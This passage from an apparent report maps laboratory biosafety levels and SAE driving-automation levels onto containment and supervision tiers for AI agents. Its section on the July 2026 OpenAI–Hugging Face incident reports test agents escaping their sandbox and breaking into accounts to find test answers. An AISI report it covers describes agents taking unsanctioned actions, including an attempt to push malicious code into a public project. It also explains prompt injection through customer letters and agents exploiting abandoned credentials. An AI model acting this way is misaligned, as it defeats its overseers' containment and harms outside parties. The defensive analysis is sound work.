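Escapes show a different pattern from infections. According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, which draws on the same review, three quarters of the escapes involved risk group 3 pathogens. It also describes six escapes of the SARS virus: four from one BSL-3 laboratory in China, one from a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore and one from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan. Blacksell and colleagues count it as an escape when a worker catches an infection and unknowingly spreads it outside the laboratory.

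*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), a newer review, extends the period to 2024 and analyses 712 infections from 250 reports. Research laboratories had 276 infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories had 227 infections and five deaths. Needlestick injuries and ineffective use of protective equipment or containment were major risk factors in both. Dhawan and colleagues consider most causes unknown or under-reported, which is another reason to be wary of exact percentages.

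A list of qualifications is also not enough to judge someone's competence. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) examined nine incidents that led to infections. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience with pathogens. This is a reason to check how someone performs the actual procedure, although nine cases without a comparison group can't show that experience is useless.

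Better data would require better reporting. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* reports that few countries require laboratories to report accidents, and *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* found every earlier list incomplete, partly because the underlying reports rely on self-reporting. The existing records are good enough to justify checking staff as carefully as equipment, but not to justify cutting back on barriers, because they leave out the infections that barriers prevented.

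### Who approves the work

In the United States, the scientist running a project often cannot choose the biosafety level alone. Institutions that receive NIH funding for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must follow the NIH Guidelines as a condition of that funding, whereas BMBL is advisory. The Guidelines give the decision to an institutional biosafety committee.

The Guidelines sort experiments by the approval they need. One class needs approval from both NIH and the committee before work starts. It includes cloning toxins that kill half the animals tested at doses below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. Other experiments, including the transfer of genetic material into human participants, need only the committee's approval in advance. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) of Interest to IBCs* (2009) describes a lower-risk class that requires notice to the committee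 "simultaneous with initiation", so researchers can begin as soon as they file it. Some experiments are exempt.

These review classes are separate from the biosafety levels, which determine the precautions in the laboratory. A review class determines who must approve the work and when. A committee may also reject the biosafety level a scientist proposes.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, proposes replacing the Guidelines with a policy on laboratory research with biohazards in general. Besides genetically modified organisms, the policy would cover toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease) and natural pathogens that cause human disease. It would exclude genetically modified plants. An institution with any NIH funding would have to apply the policy to all the research it covers, whoever paid for it. NIH took comments on the draft until 19 October,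 and the policy takes effect six months after the final version appears, so the current Guidelines will apply until at least April 2027.

The draft committee would have at least five members, two of them with no other connection to the institution. It would assess the risks itself and examine the facilities, procedures, and staff training and expertise. Members could not review projects in which they take part or have a financial interest.

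The full committee would not have to review everything. A comparison of the old and new rules by NIH (2026) notes that the current Guidelines forbid delegated review, in which one member or a small group approves research on the committee's behalf. The draft would allow it for six kinds of work:

- natural pathogens in risk group 2;
- genetically modified organisms in risk group 1;
- transgenic organisms (those carrying genes from another organism) at BSL-1;
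- plasmids (small rings of DNA) and certain viral carriers that cannot replicate or insert themselves into a cell's DNA, if the genes they deliver are low-risk;
- well-characterised cell lines;
- toxin proteins that are not on the federal list of especially dangerous agents and toxins.

Ethics boards have a similar arrangement in expedited review. The draft also changes the rules for lowering containment and reporting incidents.

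The first item, approval by one committee member, would be more review than NIH requires today for much research on natural pathogens, because the current Guidelines cover that research only if it involves recombinant or synthetic genetic material. It may still look careless, since risk group 2 pathogens caused most of the infections that Blacksell and colleagues counted. The shortcut's dependence on risk groups is a more serious problem. NIH is itself asking whether they remain a useful baseline, particularly when scientists genetically modify the pathogen. A modification can change how a pathogen spreads without changing its entry in the published list.

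### From pathogen lists to consequences

The White House had already moved away from lists for the most dangerous research. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a policy of 28 July that replaces oversight built around a limited list of regulated pathogens with a test of what the research could lead to. It bans federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work with a pathogen or toxin that could have significant negative consequences for society and that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes:

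- making the pathogen or toxin more harmful;
- weakening immunity or the effect of vaccines against it;
- making it resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct pathogen or toxin.

A separate category covers research that could produce one of these outcomes. The lead scientist must work with a review body at the institution to weigh the risks against the benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks before the project continues. A single independent board is to serve all federal agencies. The policy also restricts research with certain foreign partners. Agencies had 120 days, until 25 November, to publish guidance. Under NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, research that NIH had already flagged stays on hold until NIH's own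 requirements are in place.

A list is quick to use because anyone can check whether a pathogen is on it. But it can subject a harmless experiment to heavy scrutiny because of the pathogen's name, and miss a dangerous experiment on an unlisted pathogen. The consequence test can avoid both errors, but to apply it people must predict an experiment's result, and there is little difference between work that "could result" in harm and work that "could potentially result" in one of the seven outcomes. Scientists and their institutions make the first prediction, although they have an interest in the project going ahead.

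## Setting containment levels for software agents

A laboratory supervisor considers the pathogen and then the procedure before choosing a biosafety level. The operator of an AI agent can work in the same order, starting with what the agent can reach. For a retailer's complaints system, that includes reading orders, emailing customers and paying refunds.

### From access to barriers

The operator first lists everything the AI agent can reach, including things nobody meant to give it. The list should include the order records, the mailbox and the payment account, along with other folders on the machine, passwords saved in settings files, the office network and forgotten accounts. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about identity systems for AI agents, warns that an agent with strictly limited access may still find an abandoned credential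 and use it to gain more access.

A second list describes how each task uses that access. To summarise last month's complaints, the AI agent needs the order records but not the payment account or outgoing mail. To pay a refund, it needs the payment account but only one customer's order. These tasks correspond to the procedures in a laboratory.

The operator then chooses barriers close to the running program. Usually the AI agent gets its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. According to the University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI*, the agent can still reach the files of its current project, the network within set rules, and anything the user deliberately brings in. It can't reach the user's other files, the programs running on the user's computer, or passwords the user hasn't shared. The chipmaker NVIDIA advises blocking changes to configuration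 files wherever they are, because they often control software that runs outside the sandbox.

Network rules and credentials form further barriers around the organisation. Network rules restrict which addresses the AI agent can contact, so an attacker who gains control of it can't have it send files to any address they choose. Credentials restrict what the agent can do at the addresses it can reach. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity instead of an employee's password, with credentials that grant few permissions and expire soon. Long-lived keys are convenient, but anyone who obtains one can use it, and people often leave them unprotected in logs and settings files.

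A barrier helps only if everything the AI agent does passes through it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of IronClaw, a program for running AI agents. When the agent calls a tool directly, IronClaw confines the tool to the agent's workspace and a list of permitted web addresses. But it doesn't confine tools that the agent reaches through a server using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. The operator should therefore check the barriers against each item on the first list.

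Before real work starts, someone should also test the barriers, for instance by having the AI agent request a forbidden file and an unlisted address. The last step is to record the reasoning. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) includes this in its definition of a sandbox, which must isolate and monitor a system, capture evidence, and come with explicit assumptions about the remaining risk. The retailer's record might state that the summarising task has no outgoing mail because customers' letters could contain planted instructions. An employee who later wants to email the summaries can then see how that would change the risk.

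### Four containment settings

A permission scheme can use four settings as its containment tiers. They range from one with no outside access to one with live access to production systems, which customers and staff depend on. The tiers have names instead of numbers to avoid confusion with the biosafety or SAE levels.

| Setting | What the AI agent can reach | Barriers close to the program | Barriers around the organisation | Example from the complaints system |
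|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Files that the operator copies in | Its own virtual machine, deleted after each run | No network and no credentials; a person carries the results out | Testing a new version on invented complaints |
| Read-only | Selected records and listed websites | The same, plus writing only in its own workspace | Network rules; credentials that cannot change anything and expire with the task | Summarising last month's complaints |
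| Rehearsal | A copy of the production systems, which it may change | The same, plus a way to restore the copy | Credentials that production systems reject; no mail to outsiders | Trying out a new refund rule |
| Live | Named production systems and, through them, other people | The same, plus limits on the speed and number of actions | A checkpoint that holds the credentials and tests each request against set rules | Emailing customers and paying refunds |

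The operator should choose the most closed setting in which the AI agent can still do the task. Sometimes the task is too hazardous to run in the setting it needs. A new model that nobody has tried on refunds, for example, may be fit only for rehearsal, but paying refunds requires live access. The operator then has to leave the task to people or split it, perhaps by letting the agent prepare a list of refunds for a clerk to pay.

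An AI agent with read-only access can still leak information, because it fetches a web page by sending a request, and the request can carry information out. A list of permitted sites limits who could receive that information. If the agent rehearses on a copy containing real customer data, the copy needs as much protection as the original, so invented data is better wherever it is adequate.

*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of threats and defences, notes that sandboxing can slow AI agents down and make them less usable. Staff who find a closed setting unworkable may well run the agent elsewhere, so it makes sense to keep closed settings for work that needs them.

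### What carries over from laboratories

Both fields add new barriers to existing ones. The live setting keeps the virtual machine and file limits of the more closed settings. *Isolation layers*, Docker's documentation for a commercial sandbox, describes five layers around each AI agent: a separate operating system kernel, network rules, a private copy of Docker's engine, limits on files, and a proxy (an intermediary program) that handles credentials.

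The comparison with biosafety levels is looser than it appears. Laboratories use stronger containment for more dangerous work, but an agent on a live task has weaker containment because the operator has opened the network and added several narrower controls to compensate. Of the four settings, the live one has the most barriers and is still the riskiest.

The most useful feature to borrow is probably a second barrier that assumes the first has failed. A BSL-3 room has inward airflow in case something gets out of the safety cabinet. An operator can apply the idea by supposing that the AI agent has complete control of its virtual machine and asking what it still can't do. If the machine contains the payment password, there is very little the agent can't do. If a checkpoint outside the machine holds the password and rejects any refund above $50, the agent can only make small payments, and a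 daily cap would limit their number. The Cambridge arrangement similarly keeps the sign-in token on the user's computer, outside the sandbox.

The setting, like a biosafety level, applies to the task, so the complaints system could move through all four settings in a week with the same model and name.

### Published mappings

The closest published mapping of biosafety levels to AI agents is *Securing autonomous agents* (2026), a September blog post by Delinea, which sells access-control software. It argues that companies should treat AI agents like viruses in a laboratory, and places them between BSL-2 and BSL-3. It counts the sandbox as primary containment and the controls between the agent and a company's systems as secondary containment.

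| In the laboratory | Delinea's equivalent |
|---|---|
| Open-bench technique and protective equipment, BSL-1 and BSL-2 | Limits on the privileges of the AI agent's own process |
| Biological safety cabinet | Sandbox around the running AI agent |
| Directional airflow and sealed rooms, BSL-3 and BSL-4 | Proxy that inspects traffic to company systems |
| Registration of the facility, decontamination before exit | Command filtering, audit of sessions, control of extra privileges |
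| Level set by risk assessment | Access limited to the task or session |

Every row of the table but the last names a product that the post promotes. Buying both barriers from one supplier could weaken the second, since a shared fault might disable both. The post describes BSL-3 controls as federally regulated, although the manual that sets them out is advisory. The post is right, however, in its main technical point that the second barrier should check the AI agent's actual traffic rather than rely on the agent's account of its actions. Delinea itself calls the mapping a useful heuristic and not a certified methodology.

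The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, classifies isolation on three axes in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*: which tools the model can use, how well the host computer is protected from it, and what it can contact over the network. Technical leads and the senior staff responsible choose the combination for each test. The scheme doesn't use biosafety terms.

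Three axes can describe cases that a single ladder can't, such as a test with a well-protected host and an open network. The four settings tie network access and credentials together to keep the scheme short. If a task fits none of them, the operator can record the axes separately.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit known weaknesses in software. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the company had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to see the models' full abilities. It intended the test environment to be isolated, but AI agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

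Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI had confirmed its models broke into four accounts at four other public services.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. By Forlini's timeline, the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, Hugging Face knew then that an AI agent was responsible, but not which model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's own security alert to 19 July. Its investigators linked the alert to the attack on 20 July, eleven days after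 the attack began, and the company disclosed the link the next day. One of OpenAI's teams had seen AI agents use the internet without permission in late May, but the company did not yet understand what this meant for containment.

Critics put more of the blame on the containment than OpenAI did at first. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that the test did not seem well sandboxed or well monitored. Joshua Saxe, who co-founded a security start-up, thought OpenAI should probably have cut the environment off completely, though he did not know the details of the set-up. Lawfare accuses the company of presenting a containment failure as an advertisement for its models. OpenAI gave the critics some support in August, when it admitted that it had missed signs and promised more isolated sandboxes.

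Whoever is right about the blame, a test of hacking skill with loosened safeguards belongs in the sealed setting. This applies even to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, which OpenAI released to the public the same month. Customers used it for other purposes and with its safeguards on, so knowing which model was being tested was not enough to decide how much containment the test needed. A second barrier also needs an alarm, because OpenAI's own alert came days after the victim had detected the intrusion.

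### A pathogen does not plan

Unlike a virus, an AI agent can look for gaps in its containment and try one route after another. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the July attack failed, but the attack continued. Delinea concludes that auditing containment once a year is not enough, because an AI agent, or a person attacking through it, can adapt to a known control.

Laboratory staff, unlike microbes, can plan. They also take shortcuts and misjudge risks, so biosafety includes controls for people: restricted entry, training, checks on how they carry out procedures, and review by someone outside the project. Because an AI agent also plans, these controls suit it better than the ones designed for microbes. An operator can restrict the agent's access through credentials, watch it do the task in rehearsal, and have a colleague from another team read the logs.

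The reply is only partly right. A careless laboratory worker risks infection and so has a reason to want the barriers to hold, but an AI agent has no such reason, and a barrier may be only an obstacle to finishing its task.

### Harm can come in

Laboratory barriers mostly stop pathogens from escaping, and, as Delinea points out, a pathogen cannot persuade a researcher to take off a protective suit. With an AI agent, however, the trouble may start with something it reads, such as a complaint that contains a hidden instruction to refund every order.

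The biosafety comparison works better if the planted text is the pathogen and the AI agent is the worker who catches it. Laboratories limit workers' exposure, and they also have to allow for an infected worker passing the disease on. Malicious prompts can likewise spread from one AI agent to another, according to work by Peigné and colleagues cited in *Agentic AI Security*. Limiting contact between the agents reduced their exposure but made them less efficient at working together. The retailer could let one AI agent read the letters and pass only an order number and a type of complaint to a second agent that prepares refunds.

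A planted instruction is harder to detect than an infection in a laboratory worker. Doctors can test the worker for many diseases, but the instruction may look like any other sentence. Delinea recommends checking incoming material and its source, but acknowledges that its own tool for this covers less than a laboratory's physical barriers do. The operator should assume that some planted text will get through and rely on the second barrier to limit its effects.

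### The work is outside

The most serious problem with the biosafety comparison is that complete containment would remove much of the reason for having an AI agent. A laboratory can study a virus for years without releasing it, but a complaints system that can't reach any customers is of little use to the retailer.

An AI agent with internet access can do damage even without escaping its sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI discovered the activity on 28 July 2026 and has found no resulting real-world harm.

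None of the AI agents had tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", and it now requires a justification for granting internet access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that an AI agent's mistakes can affect strangers who never agreed to the operator's decisions about risk.

Laboratories release useful things, such as test results for doctors, and a BSL-4 laboratory decontaminates whatever goes out. An operator can likewise release an AI agent's work while keeping the agent itself contained. This works for reports, drafts and code that someone can check first, but not for a live conversation with a customer, because the agent has to interact with someone outside to do the work. In that case, protection has to come mainly from supervision, including having a person approve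 some actions.

### Copies cost almost nothing

Pathogens need a host and time to replicate, but a person or a program can copy a password or an entire AI agent in seconds, and the original shows no sign of it. An operator may run hundreds of copies at once, all with the same weakness. Containment also has to cover what a run leaves behind, because separate runs can affect one another. In the AISI test, later AI agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left on a public site.

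The best defence against copied credentials is to make the copies useless. NIST points to credentials that work only if the sender can also prove possession of a matching cryptographic key, which defeats many token thefts. Other questions about identity remain open. In February 2026, NIST asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* whether an AI agent's identity should last only for a task and whether organisations should tie it to particular hardware.

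The ease of copying software also helps the operator. Staff can delete a suspect machine and rebuild it from a clean copy, or attack a duplicate to test whether the barriers hold. Laboratories don't have these options when a worker is exposed. However, rebuilding a machine does not undo the theft of files that someone has already taken from it.

### No agreed classification of hazards

Laboratories can start from a pathogen's published risk group, but operators of AI agents have no agreed equivalent. Delinea acknowledges that the industry lacks a standard way to decide which tier an agent needs for a given task and set of data. Anthropic's levels describe that company's own safeguards, and scoring systems such as ARC are still proposals.

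If operators applied CDC's cautious rule for poorly understood organisms to AI agents, they would start an untested model in a more closed setting than its predecessor. This is a sensible default, but developers replace their models every few months, so an operator may never gather enough experience with any of them to relax the restrictions.

The missing list is a smaller problem than the missing evidence about what goes wrong. An operator can assess access and tasks without a list, and WHO has stopped matching risk groups to levels. Biosafety has decades of infection records, though they are patchy. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central register of incidents and near misses involving AI in biology, which would build on existing reporting systems such as the US Federal Select Agent Program. A similar register for software could record the task, the containment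 setting, the barrier that failed and who noticed. It could include incidents such as the unauthorised internet use that an OpenAI team saw in late May.

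## How driving automation levels divide work between driver and system

When an AI agent deals with customers directly, its operator has to rely mainly on supervision, which can be described using the driving automation levels. SAE International defines these levels in its J3016 standard, last revised in April 2021.

### The driving task and its limits

SAE International calls the work of driving in traffic the dynamic driving task and separates it from decisions about a trip, such as where to go and when. The task consists of steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling to other road users. Someone who orders a robotaxi chooses the destination but performs none of this task.

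Watching and responding are together called object and event detection and response, which is a separate skill from steering. A system can keep a car between the lane markings and still miss a lorry stopped across the road.

Fallback is the response when the system fails or the car leaves the feature's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the feature is designed for. An ODD can combine limits on road type, area, speed, weather and time of day, all of which must be met for the feature to work as intended.

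In one of SAE International's examples, a system that drives in motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene and alerts the person in the driver's seat, who takes over and steers around it. In another, a driverless car in a city centre develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the road shoulder and calls for help. The driverless car has reached a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. The car in the traffic jam didn't need to reach one because a person could keep driving it. A serious fault may force a car to stop in its lane, so a minimal risk condition isn't always safe.

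### Six levels from four questions

Four facts determine a feature's automation level: who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and responds, who performs the fallback, and whether the operational design domain (ODD) is limited.

A feature is at Level 0 if the driver does all the steering and speed control. Automatic emergency braking doesn't change the level, because a momentary intervention doesn't change the driver's job. A system that continuously handles either steering or speed is at Level 1. One that handles both is at Level 2 if the driver still has to watch the road. If the system also watches the road, its level depends on who responds when it fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. A feature that relies on a person to respond, even occasionally, is at Level 3. A feature that can always reach a minimal risk condition by itself is at Level 4,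 or at Level 5 if it can drive wherever a typically skilled driver reasonably could.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
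| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The person's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver supervises constantly and must notice the system's mistakes. A Level 3 user may look away from the road but must be able to respond to an alert, or to an obvious fault such as a burst tyre. SAE International compares the alert to a fire alarm, which people can hear without listening for it. After the alert, the system must keep driving for at least several seconds to give the user time to take over.

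At Level 4 the user can sleep. If the user asks to drive, the system may delay handing over control, for example until the car is out of a tight bend. A Level 3 system must hand over immediately. The distinction between these two levels caused enough trouble that clarifying it was the main change in the 2021 edition, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

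That edition also defined remote assistance and remote driving. Suppose a driverless car stops in front of an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to go on. The car still does all the driving, so it stays at Level 4. If the remote worker steers and brakes instead, they are driving remotely, which SAE International doesn't count as automation.

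### What a level leaves out

A level describes the manufacturer's design and the roles it assigns, whether or not anyone fulfils them. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still by definition responsible for the fallback. A Level 4 test car stays at Level 4 even if a test driver supervises every trip. Manufacturers assign the levels themselves, and SAE International acknowledges that no set of tests could conclusively verify them.

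The levels do not measure safety. SAE International says that the standard "imposes no requirements, nor confers or implies any judgment in terms of system performance". A higher level also does not mean that a system is more capable. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers, with nothing to avoid. SAE International considers a Level 3 car that drives on open roads in bad weather much harder to build than such a shuttle.

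The same reasoning applies to some Level 2 cars. In *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD*, Langness (2026) describes trying a supervised system in San Francisco that is supposed to drive from door to door. A Level 4 shuttle that runs along a single closed street could not attempt that trip.

A proper description of a feature has to give its operational design domain (ODD) as well as its level. SAE International calls this combination a usage specification, for instance "Level 3, in heavy traffic on certain motorways". Level 3 and 4 features must prevent their own use outside the ODD, but Level 1 and 2 features need not, so it may be up to the driver to notice that the road is unsuitable.

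### Drivers' attention at Level 2

The largest body of evidence on Level 2 comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, which investigated Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a set speed or distance from the car in front, and Tesla classes it as Level 2. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside about half, mostly because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

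- In 211 crashes, the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least to hit less hard.
- In 145, it left the road in slippery conditions, outside Tesla's recommendations for using the system.
- In 111, it left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been in view for 109 of the frontal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that it was in view for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was in view for at least ten. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's reaction, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on whether they were paying attention.

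Crash records can't show how often supervision works, because they leave out every trip on which a driver noticed a hazard in time to avoid a crash. NHTSA also found gaps in Tesla's data, which come largely from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police, so the true crash rate under Autopilot is uncertain.

NHTSA based its case against Autopilot's design partly on a comparison with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems. When a driver corrected the steering, Autopilot's automatic steering switched off, while the other systems paused and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought switching off could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers' attention with a system that would operate in many situations. At least 13 fatal crashes involved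 apparent misuse that NHTSA considered foreseeable.

Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot in December 2023, promising better warnings and less confusion about which functions were on. NHTSA then opened a further inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

More recent cases involve system mistakes as well as driver inattention. In October 2025 NHTSA began examining 2.88 million Teslas with "Full Self-Driving", a more ambitious system that also requires supervision. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (新华社 [Xinhua], 2026) lists 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on a red light.

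Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further deaths in November but noted that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn. A report that the system was on does not show that it caused the crash. Still, a Level 2 driver is there to catch errors such as running a red light, and a driver who has seen the car stop correctly many times may not be ready when it fails to.

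### Taking over at Level 3

A Level 3 user doesn't have to spot the problem but must take over in time. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 520 average take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h covers about 75 metres. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

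Several conditions made a large difference to how quickly drivers took over. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, which suggests that repeated trials make them look quicker than they would be on an ordinary day. In a handful of studies, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to an alert with sound or vibration than to a purely visual one, and about 1.2 seconds slower if their eyes had been closed beforehand.

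Crashes depend on the slowest responses, such as that of a driver who is asleep, so an average of under three seconds does not show that a system gives enough time by driving for several seconds after its alert. Zhang and colleagues therefore declined to recommend a safe time allowance. They cite an earlier review that considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered ten seconds adequate. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people may behave differently when a crash could hurt them.

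A later review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, linked shorter take-over times to harsher braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. This may be partly because drivers hurry when the situation is already dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster in urgent situations and slower when other traffic was involved, while the later review found the opposite in each case. Both reviews found that drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. That isn't necessarily a fault, since drivers may use the time to check their mirrors and sit up properly.

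### Level 3 cars and Level 4 robotaxis at the end of 2026

Level 3 has suffered a setback in Europe. Mercedes won German approval for its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, at the end of 2021. A Chinese trade report, 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), describes its terms. The driver could watch films or play games, and Mercedes accepted liability for crashes. But it worked only in daytime motorway congestion, at up to 64 km/h, in good weather and on roads with detailed maps. It cost €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the United States.

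The new Mercedes S-Class, launched in January, no longer offers Level 3 automation. The replacement system handles city streets as well as motorways, but the driver has to watch the road and is responsible for what happens. Mercedes' technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said that being first with a technology doesn't mean it meets customers' needs. The company now plans to skip Level 3 and expects to mass-produce Level 4 cars only after 2030.

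*BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW has also dropped Level 3 from the revised 7 Series, citing weak demand, though it is still developing the technology. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Fiat, announced a Level 3 system in February 2025 but shelved it before release. In *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (快科技, 2026), analysts at Mobility Global blame the retreat from Level 3 on its narrow operating range, high cost and infrequent use. Liability also deters manufacturers, who take on part of the responsibility for the driving when they let drivers look away.

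Waymo, by contrast, has expanded its robotaxi service by widening the ODD while staying at the same automation level. The company, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless cars within set service areas, which places them at Level 4. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service reached 14 cities in September. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company added that coverage across five areas within a week in October.

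Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulators' data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive there.

Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September. The car has no fixed steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not take over in the usual way. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards. In October, NHTSA took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones. The evidence so far is thin, as NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos and no crashes. The cars' automation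 level would not change even if the allegation is true, because obeying the speed limit is not among the criteria.

### Criticisms, alternatives and the defence

Mercedes recently replaced a Level 3 system with a Level 2 system that works on far more roads, and many customers will probably find the lower level more useful. Kim and colleagues noted that the numbering encourages people to read the levels as a ladder of progress, but this example doesn't fit that reading.

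Buyers also find the levels hard to interpret. SAE International redrew its chart to make it clearer to consumers (*SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic*, 2019). A version that Heavy Duty Trucking describes uses one colour for levels that require human supervision and another for those that don't. That distinction is probably the most important thing for a buyer to know, but the chart gives a robotaxi the same colour as a Level 3 car, whose user has to stay awake.

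Marketing adds to the confusion. NHTSA objected that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control, whereas rivals use words such as "assist". The trade press calls the more capable supervised systems "L2+" or "L2++". SAE International rejects fractional levels such as 2.5 because they make the division of work between driver and system unclear, and a plus sign does the same. The driver of an "L2++" car has to watch the road as closely as any other Level 2 driver.

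Features could instead be labeled by what the driver may do, such as "hands on", "hands off" or "eyes off". 快科技 describes the shelved Stellantis feature as hands-off and eyes-off. These labels are easier to follow than numbers, and they distinguish Level 2 systems that require hands on the wheel from those that don't. However, "eyes off" could mean either Level 3 or Level 4, so a driver would still need to know whether it is safe to fall asleep. Drivers may also take "hands off" to mean they can stop paying attention, which is the problem NHTSA found with Autopilot.

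SAE International's usage specification would solve a different part of the problem, because it states the conditions of use along with the level. Mercedes' customers would have known what they were paying for if the system had been labelled "Level 3, motorway traffic jams, daytime". That label is too long for a badge on the car, but it would fit in a sales brochure.

The main defence of J3016 is that it is a vocabulary. SAE International calls it "a convention based upon reasoned agreement, rather than a technical specification", and advises against loose terms such as "self-driving" and "autonomous". This is a good reply to the criticism that the levels don't measure safety. It is a less convincing reply to the criticism that they confuse buyers, because SAE's guiding principles include being useful to the media and in public discourse.

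Regulators can use the automation levels without treating them as safety ratings. In the Autopilot case, NHTSA did not dispute Tesla's Level 2 classification. It took Level 2 to mean that the driver must supervise constantly, then examined whether the car's design kept drivers supervising.

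## Setting supervision levels for software agents

An operator who lets an AI agent pay refunds has to decide what the supervising clerk will do, then check that the clerk can do it and does. Several published scales help with the decision. The check is just as important, because people in a 2026 experiment approved many actions that went beyond the task they were supervising.

### Published scales and what they grade

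*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an AI agent to operate without user involvement. Its five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper treats the level as a design choice, so a developer could build the same model and tools into a product at any of the five.

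The paper illustrates the levels with a single request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. At Level 1 the user does the research and the AI agent helps by suggesting search terms, summarising reports and completing lines of code. The user decides what to do next. At Level 2 the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. In the example, the user gives the agent the reading and keeps the data analysis. When the agent meets a paywall, it tells the user, who lets it skip the article. The user can take over any of the agent's work at any time.

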